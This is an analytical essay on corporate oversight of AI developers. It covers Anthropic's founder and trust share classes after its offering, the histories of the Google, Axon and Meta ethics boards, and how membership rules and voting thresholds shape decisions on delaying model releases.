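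| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Class F is a single share whose number of votes changes with the number of votes held by all the other shares. If the other shares together have 10 billion votes on a general matter, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, or 50.1% of the total. Issuing more Class A shares therefore never dilutes the founders' majority.

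The seven founders' economic stake is much smaller, something like 13%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options. At $83 a share, these were worth roughly $141 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the whole company at about $1.1 trillion at that price.

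The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, says a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need a higher threshold. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum.

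Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Under the registration statement, the Class F share was to be created immediately before the offering closed, so the founders' majority is now in effect. The Tech Portal's account of the amended filing of 2 November gives the same division of power and adds that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

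### What the trust can do about a release

Anthropic's trustees don't run the company or approve its models. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit also found no such direct power in the prospectus. To have the chief executive dismissed, the trust would have to elect directors willing to do it.

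loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes another power in the charter as it stood shortly before the offering. Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops, a pseudonymous writer, thinks the purpose is to give the trustees time to act through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from a Swiss business magazine, goes further and claims that the trust can stop company decisions. That is true at most indirectly, because the trust's votes cover the choice of directors and not the decisions themselves.

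It is also unclear whether the trust fully controls a majority of the directors. HeadTopics, which rewrites other outlets' news, reports that the trust alone elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This is consistent with The Tech Portal's figure of four out of seven if the seventh counts as one of the trust's directors. According to the registration statement, the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which leaves room for an exception like the seventh.

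The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

If the trustees want to stop a release that the founders support, they can replace three directors with people who share their concerns. But if the three directors on the founders' side vote for the release, the seventh decides, and the trustees can't replace that person without the committee's consent. The trustees would therefore need to persuade at least one director they can't remove on their own. Their appointees might also disagree with them, since directors have to use their own judgement and the trust cannot give them orders.

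A vacancy could also put the trust at a disadvantage. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, leaving three directors on each side, and the charter then let the chief executive break ties. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat.

Despite these limits, the special share is easier to enforce than a contract. If Anthropic refused to recognise a director whom the trust had lawfully elected, the trust could ask a Delaware court to rule on who the directors are. The court would not have to estimate the harm in dollars, and the company's managers would have to answer to the directors the court recognised.

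### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave shareholders a way to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust in case the trustees became incompetent or hostile to the company. According to an early Anthropic statement collected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A legal account quoted in the post calls this a "failsafe" that protects shareholders. The company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can also enforce the trust agreement.

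The failsafe could weaken the trust severely or hardly at all, depending on the required vote and who owns the shares. If the founders and a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would have to worry about how they would react before every unpopular decision.

Before the offering, the charter gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust, according to loops. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. This fits Delaware law's general rule that a class of shares votes separately on charter changes that would damage its special rights. As the only holder of Class T, the trust could normally block such a change. Because the charter had no failsafe for overruling the trust, loops presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

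Under the offering, the founders now have 50.1% of general votes and employees have shares of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but his list of main findings does not give the vote they would need. The filing's cover page does not give it either, and states only that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters". Libnanews mentions separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement but does not name them.

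Mowshowitz's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The new share classes would explain it if the rules for changing the trust count Class F votes and also require Class E approval. Employees could then protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders, although the company decides whom it employs. The claim would be wrong if changes still required the trust's consent. Readers can check this in the filing's description of its capital stock.

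The threshold for changing the trust matters a great deal now that the founders begin with a majority. Suppose it were two thirds of general votes and the Class F share counted. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the other votes. At 85%, they would need about 70% of the other votes. Their own Class A shares would cover part of this in either case.

The trust agreement would show how the failsafe works and who can invoke it. Before the offering, loops argued that Anthropic should immediately publish both it and a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose, and thought the company might release them as part of the offering. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 documents attached to the registration statement and highlights contracts with Google, Amazon and the chip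 company Broadcom, but the count alone does not establish that the trust agreement is among them.

The balance between the trust and the founders will also change over time. According to Libnanews, the founders begin to lose their special share if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors outside the trust's control. The trust would keep its own seats as long as the Class T share existed.

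The Standard reports that from that point, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This would slow an investor who bought enough shares to dominate the general vote. Under the filing, rules tied to the public benefit purpose would still bind the directors if someone outside the trust obtained the Class T share.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's formal powers support this view, because the trustees can choose directors who care about safety but have no procedure of their own for judging a model.

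### One board for several companies

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an external board could contract with several companies, which would let it build up more expertise and spread its costs. They mention this only briefly, but it could solve some of the problems of external boards.

Expertise is probably the larger gain. A board that reviews one company's models might handle a few major releases a year, while a board with four clients would see several times as many and could compare how companies test for the same danger. If one company found that a new attack defeated its safeguards, the board would know to ask the others about it. The board could also apply the same standard to all its clients, which would weaken the excuse that a competitor faces looser rules.

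Sharing a board saves money because some costs, such as lawyers, secure offices and a permanent staff, don't depend on the number of clients. If these come to $6 million a year and each client adds $2 million of work, a board for one company costs $8 million a year, while a board shared by four costs $14 million, or $3.5 million each. Full-time experts are also easier to justify on a shared board, because they would have enough work between any one company's launches.

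A shared board also depends less on any single client. If one of four clients that pay equal fees threatens to leave, the board stands to lose a quarter of its income instead of all of it. A company that left would probably also attract attention, because its competitors would still be members.

Companies sharing a board would need to trust it with secrets valuable to their rivals. The board could assign separate staff to each client, but this would reduce the exchange of knowledge that makes a shared board attractive. It could pass on general lessons about a type of attack without revealing whose model was vulnerable, although with only four clients, the others might guess which company it was.

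A board shared by rival companies could also raise problems under competition law. If the companies used it to agree on when to release their products, regulators might treat this as a cartel. The risk seems smaller if the board judges each model separately against published safety criteria and never coordinates launch dates or prices.

A shared board's mistakes would also affect every company it oversees. Suppose each of four separate boards has a 20% chance of overlooking a new type of hazard, and any board that notices it warns the others. If their failures are independent, all four overlook it in one case in 625, compared with one in five for a single shared board. In practice, separate boards would read the same research and hire similar people, so their failures would overlap and the difference would be smaller. Companies could keep some of the benefits of both arrangements by sharing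 technical experts while each keeps its own board to make decisions.

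## Appointing and removing members

An oversight body's members make its decisions, whatever its legal form. A company that can choose and replace those members may not need any other power over the body. Even a company reluctant to give up power could accept a strong external board, giving up little as long as it controlled appointments and removals.

### First members and their successors

A company's board of directors can appoint the first members itself, as Axon's did. It can also set up a formation committee, a temporary group that searches for candidates and appoints them, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues think a formation committee is often advisable, because choosing members takes time and expertise. The company still decides who sits on the committee, so this reduces its influence over appointments but doesn't eliminate it.

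The first appointments matter most because a bad choice can destroy the board before it has earned any trust. They can also shape the board for decades if members elect their own successors. If three of the first five members share management's outlook and always vote for people like themselves, they can keep their majority indefinitely without the company intervening again.

If the company fills vacancies on the board, it can gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues therefore think a board is more independent when it chooses its own new members. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both do this to some extent. The table draws on Schuett and colleagues for Meta's rules. For the trust, it uses Anthropic's account and one by the trust's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

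| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| First members | A formation committee appointed them | Anthropic's board of directors chose them after a year-long search |
| Later members | A committee of the board's members selects them; trustees whom Meta appointed make the formal appointment | The trustees elect them, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive |
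| Term | Three years | One year |
| Renewal | Twice, for nine years at most | Anthropic's account mentions no limit |
| Size | 22 members in 2023 | Five seats |

At Meta, the public can also suggest candidates, and the selection committee checks their qualifications and backgrounds. Anthropic's trustees have the final say on their successors, but they must consult the company, which gives it a chance to argue against anyone it dislikes. That may be enough to keep out a strong critic if the trustees want to stay on good terms with management.

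### Size, expertise and hours

Schuett and colleagues found that most ethics boards had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take more cases and include people from more backgrounds, but discussion and agreement are easier on a smaller one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that boards with more work should have more members. They also warn that conflicts of interest matter more on a small board, since one compromised member makes up a fifth of a board of five but only a twentieth of a board of 20.

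A company that can change the size of a board can change its majority. If three of five members oppose the company and it adds two friendly ones, the critics become a minority of three in seven. The charter should fix the number of seats, or let only the members change it. It should also set a deadline for filling vacancies, since a company in charge of appointments could leave a seat empty after a critic departs.

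Schuett and colleagues say that most boards would benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They add that directors take senior people more seriously, which is especially useful to a board that can only advise. But senior people are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A company may also want a famous member for publicity.

Anthropic's trust shows how a body's expertise can change over time. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic still intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three trustees as of October 2026: the physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve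 chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. None of the four is mainly known for AI safety research. The trustees don't need to test models to choose directors, but a safety board with this mix of members would need a strong technical staff to judge models.

Members also need enough time. None of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues examined seemed to require full-time work. Meta's members work part-time, and Axon's board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major releases, so a safety board with two evenly spaced meetings a year would often miss a release entirely. Short hours also make members rely on management's summaries. Full-time members can investigate for themselves, but they are harder to find and depend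 more on their pay from the board.

### Conflicts of interest

Few people both understand frontier models and have no connection to a company that builds them, so excluding everyone with such a connection would leave a board short of technical knowledge. A more practical rule would bar members from owning shares in the company or working for it, and require them to disclose smaller ties and stay out of decisions that those ties affect. Someone other than the company has to apply the rule, because management could otherwise decide, for example, that a critic's work for a regulator disqualifies her.

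The prospect of a future job can compromise a member's independence as much as a current job can. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026. He later stepped down to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He may have been entirely independent as a trustee, but trustees who know the company might offer them an executive post have a reason not to antagonise it.

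A cooling-off period that bars former members from working for the company for a year or two would reduce this temptation. If Anthropic's trust has such a rule, it didn't prevent this move. Other trustees left for different reasons. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

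### Terms and removal

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos set out minimum requirements for an independent body at an AI company. Its members should have fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, meaning misconduct or a similarly serious reason. They also want the body to control its own membership. They criticise Anthropic's trust because its trustees serve only one year.

One-year terms are dangerous if the company controls renewals, because it can replace a critic when their term runs out instead of having to remove them. If a member falls out with management at a random point in their term, the company has to wait an average of six months for a one-year term to end, compared with 18 months for a three-year term. In 18 months, the member can take part in several more release decisions.

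Staggered terms end at different times. The D.C. Code's *Composition; term; qualifications; removal* sets them up for a five-member public board in Washington. One of the first members serves for two years, two serve for four and two serve for six, and every later term lasts six years. A company that controlled all appointments to a board like this could fill at most two seats at once, so it would need two rounds of appointments, two years apart, to replace a majority. If all five members had one-year terms that ended together, the company could replace the whole board at once.

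Anthropic plans to eventually stagger its directors' terms. The Standard notes that major American companies have largely moved the other way, to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. That favors annual elections if the aim is to control directors, but an oversight body that responds quickly to the company's owners is probably not doing its job.

Long, staggered terms protect members only if the company can't end them early. The City of Portland's charter gives members of one of its boards the standard protection, which is that they can be removed before their terms end only for cause. Schuett and colleagues would also require a special majority to remove a member, and would prohibit removal over the substance of a decision. An AI board's charter needs to list the permitted causes, such as taking a bribe or repeatedly missing meetings. If "damaging the company's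 reputation" were on the list, management could use it against any member who publicly objected to a launch.

Yoshino and Lemos don't say whether members should be able to serve again. On their own board, a member can seek renewal twice, and each time has a reason to please whoever decides. The committee of members that recommends renewals is a better judge than Meta would be, but trustees appointed by Meta still make the final decision. A single six-year term would remove the incentive, but it would also keep a poor member on the board for longer.

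The criticism of Anthropic is only partly convincing, because the trustees, not the company, elect the trust's members. The trust's lawyers defend the short term as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another frequently. Trustees can also serve for a long time under this system. Shah, who was the trust's first chair in 2023, still held the post in October 2026.

The one-year term is still a weakness. Three of the five trustees could drop an awkward colleague at the end of the year without giving a reason, so the company would need to win over only three people. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because nobody has to explain publicly why a term ended. By mid-2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. There is no sign that the trustees forced any of the others out. A three-year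 term would still let trustees re-evaluate each other, and would make it harder to get rid of a dissenter quietly.

### Google's council of eight

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to advise on difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members would serve during 2019, meet four times and publish a summary of their discussions.

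Two of the eight members of Google's AI ethics board drew most of the criticism. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google had withdrawn from the Pentagon's Project Maven the year before.

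Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced within days that he would not take his seat. On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter that called for James's removal and described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Segal (2019) counted 2,476 employees among the signatories, and Common Dreams (2019) reported that more than 300 outside experts and advocates also signed.

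Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports that the council had never met. Walker added a note to the announcement saying the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

Choosing the first members differently would have been the change most likely to prevent this. A formation committee could have asked employees and outside experts about a list of candidates before Google announced any names. It would have learned about the objections to James while it could still choose another conservative or explain why it wanted her. If the committee had appointed James anyway to include a wide range of political views, many employees would still have protested. But Google would have had a reasoned decision to defend, and the other members would have known about the objections before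 they joined.

The protections that Yoshino and Lemos recommend would not have kept Google's council open. If Google had been able to remove members only for cause, it could not have dismissed James over opinions she already held when it appointed her. It would have had to keep her or close the council, and it closed the council even without this constraint. Secure terms protect members from the company, but they also make mistakes in the first appointments harder to correct. A company that plans to give its members secure terms therefore has more reason to consult widely before appointing them.

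The council would also have needed protection against being shut down. A contract requiring Google to keep it running for its planned year might have given the protest time to fade, although several members could have resigned in the meantime.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board achieved much more than Google's. It advised the company for about four years, and the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, credits it with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

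Axon's board also spent more than a year on a proposal to attach a taser to a drone. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would use the drone only when they might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew that the company could reject their advice, so they worked out safeguards for a trial and began a public report.

Later that month, a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing taser-equipped drones to station in schools and other public places. Cameras under constant AI surveillance would help activate them. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the board had never evaluated this use. In *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without the consultation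 that the board's operating principles required.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but the resigning members and Fortune (2022) both give twelve, which fits the 8–4 vote.

Axon halted the Taser drone project at about the same time. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. The halt was temporary. The Markup found that in 2023 Axon was still exploring the idea and had bought Sky-Hero, a maker of military drones.

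Better membership rules would not have prevented these resignations. The members were independent enough to vote against the company, and nobody had tried to remove them. But Axon broke its promise to consult them and faced no legal consequences. A contract could have required Axon to notify the board of any new use for a weapon and wait, say, 30 days before announcing it. Smith might have broken the contract too, but the members could at least have gone to court. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, made a broader point to The Markup, that "law needs to be a backstop" for ethics.

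In September 2022, after nine members of its old ethics board had left, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president leads the council, although the company calls it independent, and that its operating principles and reports were not on the company's website. If the old board had had the right to fill its own vacancies, the three remaining members could have elected nine successors and continued under the old principles. Axon could still have abolished the board, but it would have had to do so openly instead of replacing a mostly vacant board with a weaker one.

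### Who oversees the overseers

The rules that protect members from a company also protect them from everyone else. If a board elects its own members and only they can remove one another, outsiders can do little about a board that becomes lazy, dogmatic or too friendly with management, especially when terms are long. This problem is more serious when the board has more power over the company, because a bad decision could block a useful medical model or let a dangerous model through.

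Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, and the lawyers who designed the trust compare this to hospitals and other commercial nonprofits, whose directors do the same. But American nonprofits also answer to state attorneys general, while Anthropic's trust answers mostly to the company and its shareholders, the people the trustees are supposed to check.

Schuett and colleagues suggest a "meta oversight board", a central organisation to oversee the ethics boards of several companies, but don't work out the details. It would be most useful if it dealt with the conduct of the boards rather than decisions about models. It could confirm new members, investigate conflicts of interest and decide whether there is cause to remove someone. This would require less technical knowledge than judging a model, and companies would no longer have to settle disputes about their own critics.

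One objection is that somebody must oversee the central organisation too. Adding a level only helps if the people at the top are chosen differently from those below. Meta's Oversight Board has trustees above it, but Meta appointed them, so they are a poor defence against Meta. A central organisation whose members came from AI companies would have the same weakness, and companies would gain more by capturing it because that would affect every board at once.

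Dividing the power of appointment is one way to stop the chain of overseers. On the five-member board in Washington, the mayor nominates members, the city council must consent, and no more than three members may belong to the same political party. Similarly, an AI company could nominate candidates and the central organisation could confirm or reject them, with a limit on how many members could have worked for the company. Neither side could then fill the board with its own people, though they might leave seats empty if they couldn't agree.

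Publicity is an easier check to set up, because it doesn't need another institution. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight bodies to publish reasoned decisions, and say their own board has issued more than 200. These let readers judge whether the members are doing their job. By contrast, they describe Anthropic's trust as operating in "near-total opacity". A safety board would have to keep some technical details secret, but it could still publish members' conflicts of interest, its reasons for appointing them, and an explanation from each member who leaves.

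## Voting thresholds, quorum and dissent

Even independent, well-informed members will sometimes disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and the voting rules then determine whose view prevails. Schuett and colleagues expect virtually every ethics board to decide by voting. They warn that rules that look like formalities can have a large effect, and they list most of the choices a board has to make, but recommend almost no numbers. They mention that a board could require a 67% majority for certain decisions, without naming them. They want a special majority for removing a member but leave its size open.

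### What counts as a majority

A simple majority requires more than half of the votes, and a supermajority requires a larger share, such as two thirds. Under a plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins, even if most members voted for something else.

A charter that requires "more than half" of the votes must also specify whether that means half of the members present or half of all members. For example, if a nine-member board has a quorum of five, at least five members must take part for a vote to count. When only five attend, a decision that needs a majority of the members present can pass with three votes. A decision that needs a majority of all members takes five votes, so everyone attending would have to agree.

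Meta's Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present, according to the bylaws that Schuett and colleagues quoted in 2023. Delaware law has the same default for a board of directors. It also normally requires a majority of the directors for a quorum, but a company's bylaws can lower this to one third. On a board of nine, three directors could then hold a valid meeting, and two of them could make a decision.

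A charter can also count only the votes cast, which makes a difference when members abstain (attend without voting for or against). Suppose seven of the nine members attend. Three vote to delay a model's release, two vote against a delay and two abstain. The delay passes 3–2 if only votes cast count. It fails if it needs a majority of those present, which is four, or of all members, which is five. Under both these rules, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so a member who is unsure about a model and abstains out of caution would be helping to release it.

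Members may want to abstain because they don't feel informed enough, or because they mildly disapprove of a decision but don't want to oppose it. Meta's bylaws allowed abstention except when members were deliberating on a case. A safety board could copy this exception for release decisions, but it would then have to tell its members how to vote when they are unsure. It could ask them to vote for delay whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

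Schuett and colleagues would require members with a conflict of interest to abstain, even if the board otherwise bans abstaining. The charter should leave these members out of the count. Otherwise, if two of five members have a conflict and a decision needs a majority of all five, the other three would all have to vote for it.

When there are more than two options, plurality voting can lead a board to choose one that most members oppose. Suppose four of nine members want to release a model as planned, three want to offer it only to vetted customers, and two want to delay it. The full release wins with four votes, although five members think it goes too far. The board could avoid this by voting first on whether to release the model as planned. That proposal would fail 5–4, and the members could then choose between the two more cautious options.

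A board can limit which issues its permanent members vote on and give temporary votes to outsiders. At Meta, only the members of a committee vote on that committee's business. Schuett and colleagues also suggest giving outside experts a temporary vote on an issue they know well. For example, a safety board without enough virologists could add some as voters when it reviews a model's biological capabilities. The board should choose these experts itself, because management could otherwise use the appointments to change the majority for a single decision.

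A board could also use quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel. Each member gets a fixed number of credits to divide among several decisions. Casting one vote on a decision takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine. Schuett and colleagues mention the method but expect nearly all boards to keep to one vote per person. That seems right for release decisions, because strong feelings are poor evidence that a model is dangerous, and a member who used her credits on a risky model in March might have few left for a worse one in November.

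### Quorum, absences and proxies

A quorum prevents a few members from deciding in the name of the whole board. It can be any number from one to the full membership, and Schuett and colleagues call the number needed to form a majority a natural choice. They also say that a board can set different quorums for different decisions, and that a decision taken without a quorum may be void, or voidable, meaning it stands until someone successfully challenges it. If the company has already published a model's weights, finding the approval void does not undo the release.

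A high quorum lets a minority block a vote by staying away. On a board of nine with a quorum of seven, any three members can do this. If a model launches unless the board votes to delay it, three members who favour the launch could let it go ahead without defending their position. The charter could deal with this by lowering the quorum for a second meeting on the same question.

Vacancies can also prevent a board from acting. When nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned, a quorum of more than half of all seats would have left the remaining members unable even to elect successors. A board with the right to fill vacancies therefore needs a quorum for that vote based on the members still in office. For release decisions, the charter should also set a minimum number of members, so that a few remaining members don't decide on a release alone.

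Proxy voting lets an absent member ask someone else to vote on their behalf. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could allow it in cases of illness or for less important decisions. Meta's Oversight Board prohibits it, and Delaware law doesn't let directors vote by proxy either. The main objection is that absent members commit their votes without hearing the discussion. Proxies can also concentrate power, since a chair who holds four of them on a board of nine controls a majority.

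Letting members attend remotely removes most of the need for proxies. Meta's bylaws require the full board to meet in person except in "limited and exceptional circumstances", but its committees can meet remotely and members can vote electronically. A safety board has more reason to allow remote meetings, because it may have only a few days to act. It would need a secure way to show sensitive test results to members at home.

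### What happens when a board cannot decide

A charter can require the board's approval before a release, or it can allow the release unless the board votes to delay it. If all five members of a board vote and a simple majority decides, the two rules give the same result, because at least three members must vote the same way.

When members are absent, the same opinions can lead to opposite outcomes depending on whether the board must vote to delay a model or to approve its release. Suppose any decision needs three votes, a majority of all five members, but two members are ill and the other three split 2–1 in favour of delay. If the board has to vote to delay the model, two votes are not enough and the company can release it. If the board has to approve the release, the single vote in favour is not enough and the company has to wait.

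A supermajority requirement can make a board stricter or weaker, depending on what happens when a vote fails. Suppose a board of nine needs six votes for a decision. If a model can't be released without the board's approval, any four members can block the release. If the model will be released unless the board votes to delay it, any four members can prevent the delay.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if the required majority or quorum is too high, which "could bias the board towards inaction". This warning is incomplete for model releases because the effect of inaction depends on the default rule. If the company can release a model unless the board objects, inaction allows the release of a dangerous model, whereas if the company needs the board's approval, inaction prevents the release of a safe one.

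The default also changes the company's incentives. If the company can release a model unless the board objects in time, it benefits from sending test results late or burying an important result in a long document. If release needs the board's approval, the company has a reason to send clear evidence early and help the board meet. Board members may then be tempted to leave difficult cases undecided, because the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful release than for delaying a useful one. A deadline for the board's decision would limit this, but the charter would still need a rule for what happens if the board misses it.

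Requiring the board's approval seems better for a model that may have crossed a danger threshold, because the company can release the model later if the board was too cautious, but it may not be able to undo a release. For minor updates, it makes more sense to let them go out unless members object, since a part-time board that had to approve every update would have less time for riskier models.

### How many votes it should take to delay a model

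The best threshold depends on how often members are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a board has five members who vote independently. Each votes for delay with probability 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured how accurately board members judge frontier models.

| Votes needed for a delay | Dangerous models delayed | Safe models delayed |
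|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Less than 0.1% |

A simple majority catches only slightly more dangerous models than a single member, who would delay 60% of them. Its main advantage is that it delays far fewer safe models, 6% instead of 20%. Requiring four votes makes the board much worse than a single member at catching dangerous models, because it then lets about two thirds of them through.

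To choose between these thresholds, the company also needs to estimate how common dangerous models are. Suppose 10 in every 100 are dangerous. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two delays about 2.3 more dangerous models and 18.4 more safe ones, or eight safe models for each dangerous one. The lower threshold is better if releasing a dangerous model is more than eight times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Lowering it again, to one vote, delays 48 safe models for each additional dangerous one.

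For the most severe risks, letting any two of the five members hold back a model is a reasonable compromise, if the company will accept it. Releasing a model that could kill large numbers of people is probably far more than 48 times as bad as a few months' delay, which seems to imply that any single member should be able to hold back a model. But that rule would delay two thirds of safe models, and few companies would keep such a board for long. It would also make the board's work depend on its most cautious member, who might object to every model regardless of the evidence.

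Absences change these figures. Suppose one of the five members can't attend and any decision still needs three votes. If the board must vote to delay a release, the remaining four members delay only 48% of dangerous models, down from 68% with all five present. If the board must vote to approve a release, a 2–2 split holds the model back, and the board delays 82% of dangerous models. However, this second rule also raises the share of safe models delayed to 18%, from 6% with all five present.

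### When members make the same mistake

These figures assume that members err independently, which is unlikely if they have read the same briefing. Suppose the company's summary leaves out the worrying results for three in ten dangerous models. Those models then look safe to the members, and each member votes to delay them with probability 0.2. Under simple majority voting, the board now delays 50% of dangerous models instead of 68%.

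Adding members does little to protect a board against misleading briefings. A board of 15 that decides by simple majority would delay 79% of dangerous models if its briefings were always accurate, but only 55% if three in ten were misleading. Adding more members could raise that 55% to at most 70%, because a large majority would always believe the misleading briefings.

In the extreme case, all five members always vote the same way. The board then delays 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, just as a single member would, whether the charter requires one vote or five.

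A lower threshold helps somewhat when briefings are misleading. If two votes were enough for a delay, the board of five would still delay 72% of dangerous models. But better evidence would help more. In the earlier cyber example, a board that saw only the research team's result could have voted unanimously for the wrong safeguards, and its agreement would have looked reassuring.

The board could ask two members to study the raw test results before they see the company's summary, while the others start with the summary. It could also have everyone write down a provisional vote before discussion, because members may otherwise follow the chair or whoever speaks first, even if they had noticed different problems on their own. Members should still be free to change their votes afterwards, since one of them may know something that settles the matter.

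### Ties and deadlock at Anthropic

A tied proposal normally fails for lack of a majority, but some charters let one person break ties. According to loops, Anthropic's chief executive had this power on its board of directors before the share offering, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

A vote of all seven directors could not end in a tie. But Jay Kreps's resignation in May 2026 left one of the trust's seats empty. With six directors, the chief executive needed two allies to win a vote, while his opponents needed four of the other five. An absence or abstention on a full board would have had the same effect.

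A tie-break of this kind suits a company that wants its board of directors to keep making decisions, but it would be a bad rule for a safety board. Management usually proposes the launch, so if a senior manager also broke ties, the board's uncertainty would count in favour of release. The conflict of interest rule might not prevent this, because wanting a product to succeed is part of a chief executive's job and not normally a legal conflict. A safety board would do better to let the default rule settle a tie.

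An earlier version of Anthropic's charter also contained an unusual supermajority requirement. According to loops, certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, four directors make up only 57%, so reaching 61% took five. The matters were listed in an agreement that Anthropic did not publish, so outsiders could not see what the threshold applied to.

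Very small committees are especially prone to deadlock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board of directors has two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A majority of two is two, so either member can block a decision unless a special rule applies. If they disagree about a safety problem, the natural solution is to take it to the full board. A third member would make this necessary less often.

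The seven founders' special share carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes and has a more elaborate rule for deadlock. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can control a majority of shareholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. These shareholder votes do not include decisions on individual models.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the share generally follows the Class A shareholders' votes when a majority of the continuing founders can't agree. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders can fail to reach a majority only if somebody is absent or abstains. If three are in favour, two are against and two abstain, neither side has the four votes it needs, so the share would generally follow the Class A votes. Once a founder leaves, a 3–3 split could have the same result.

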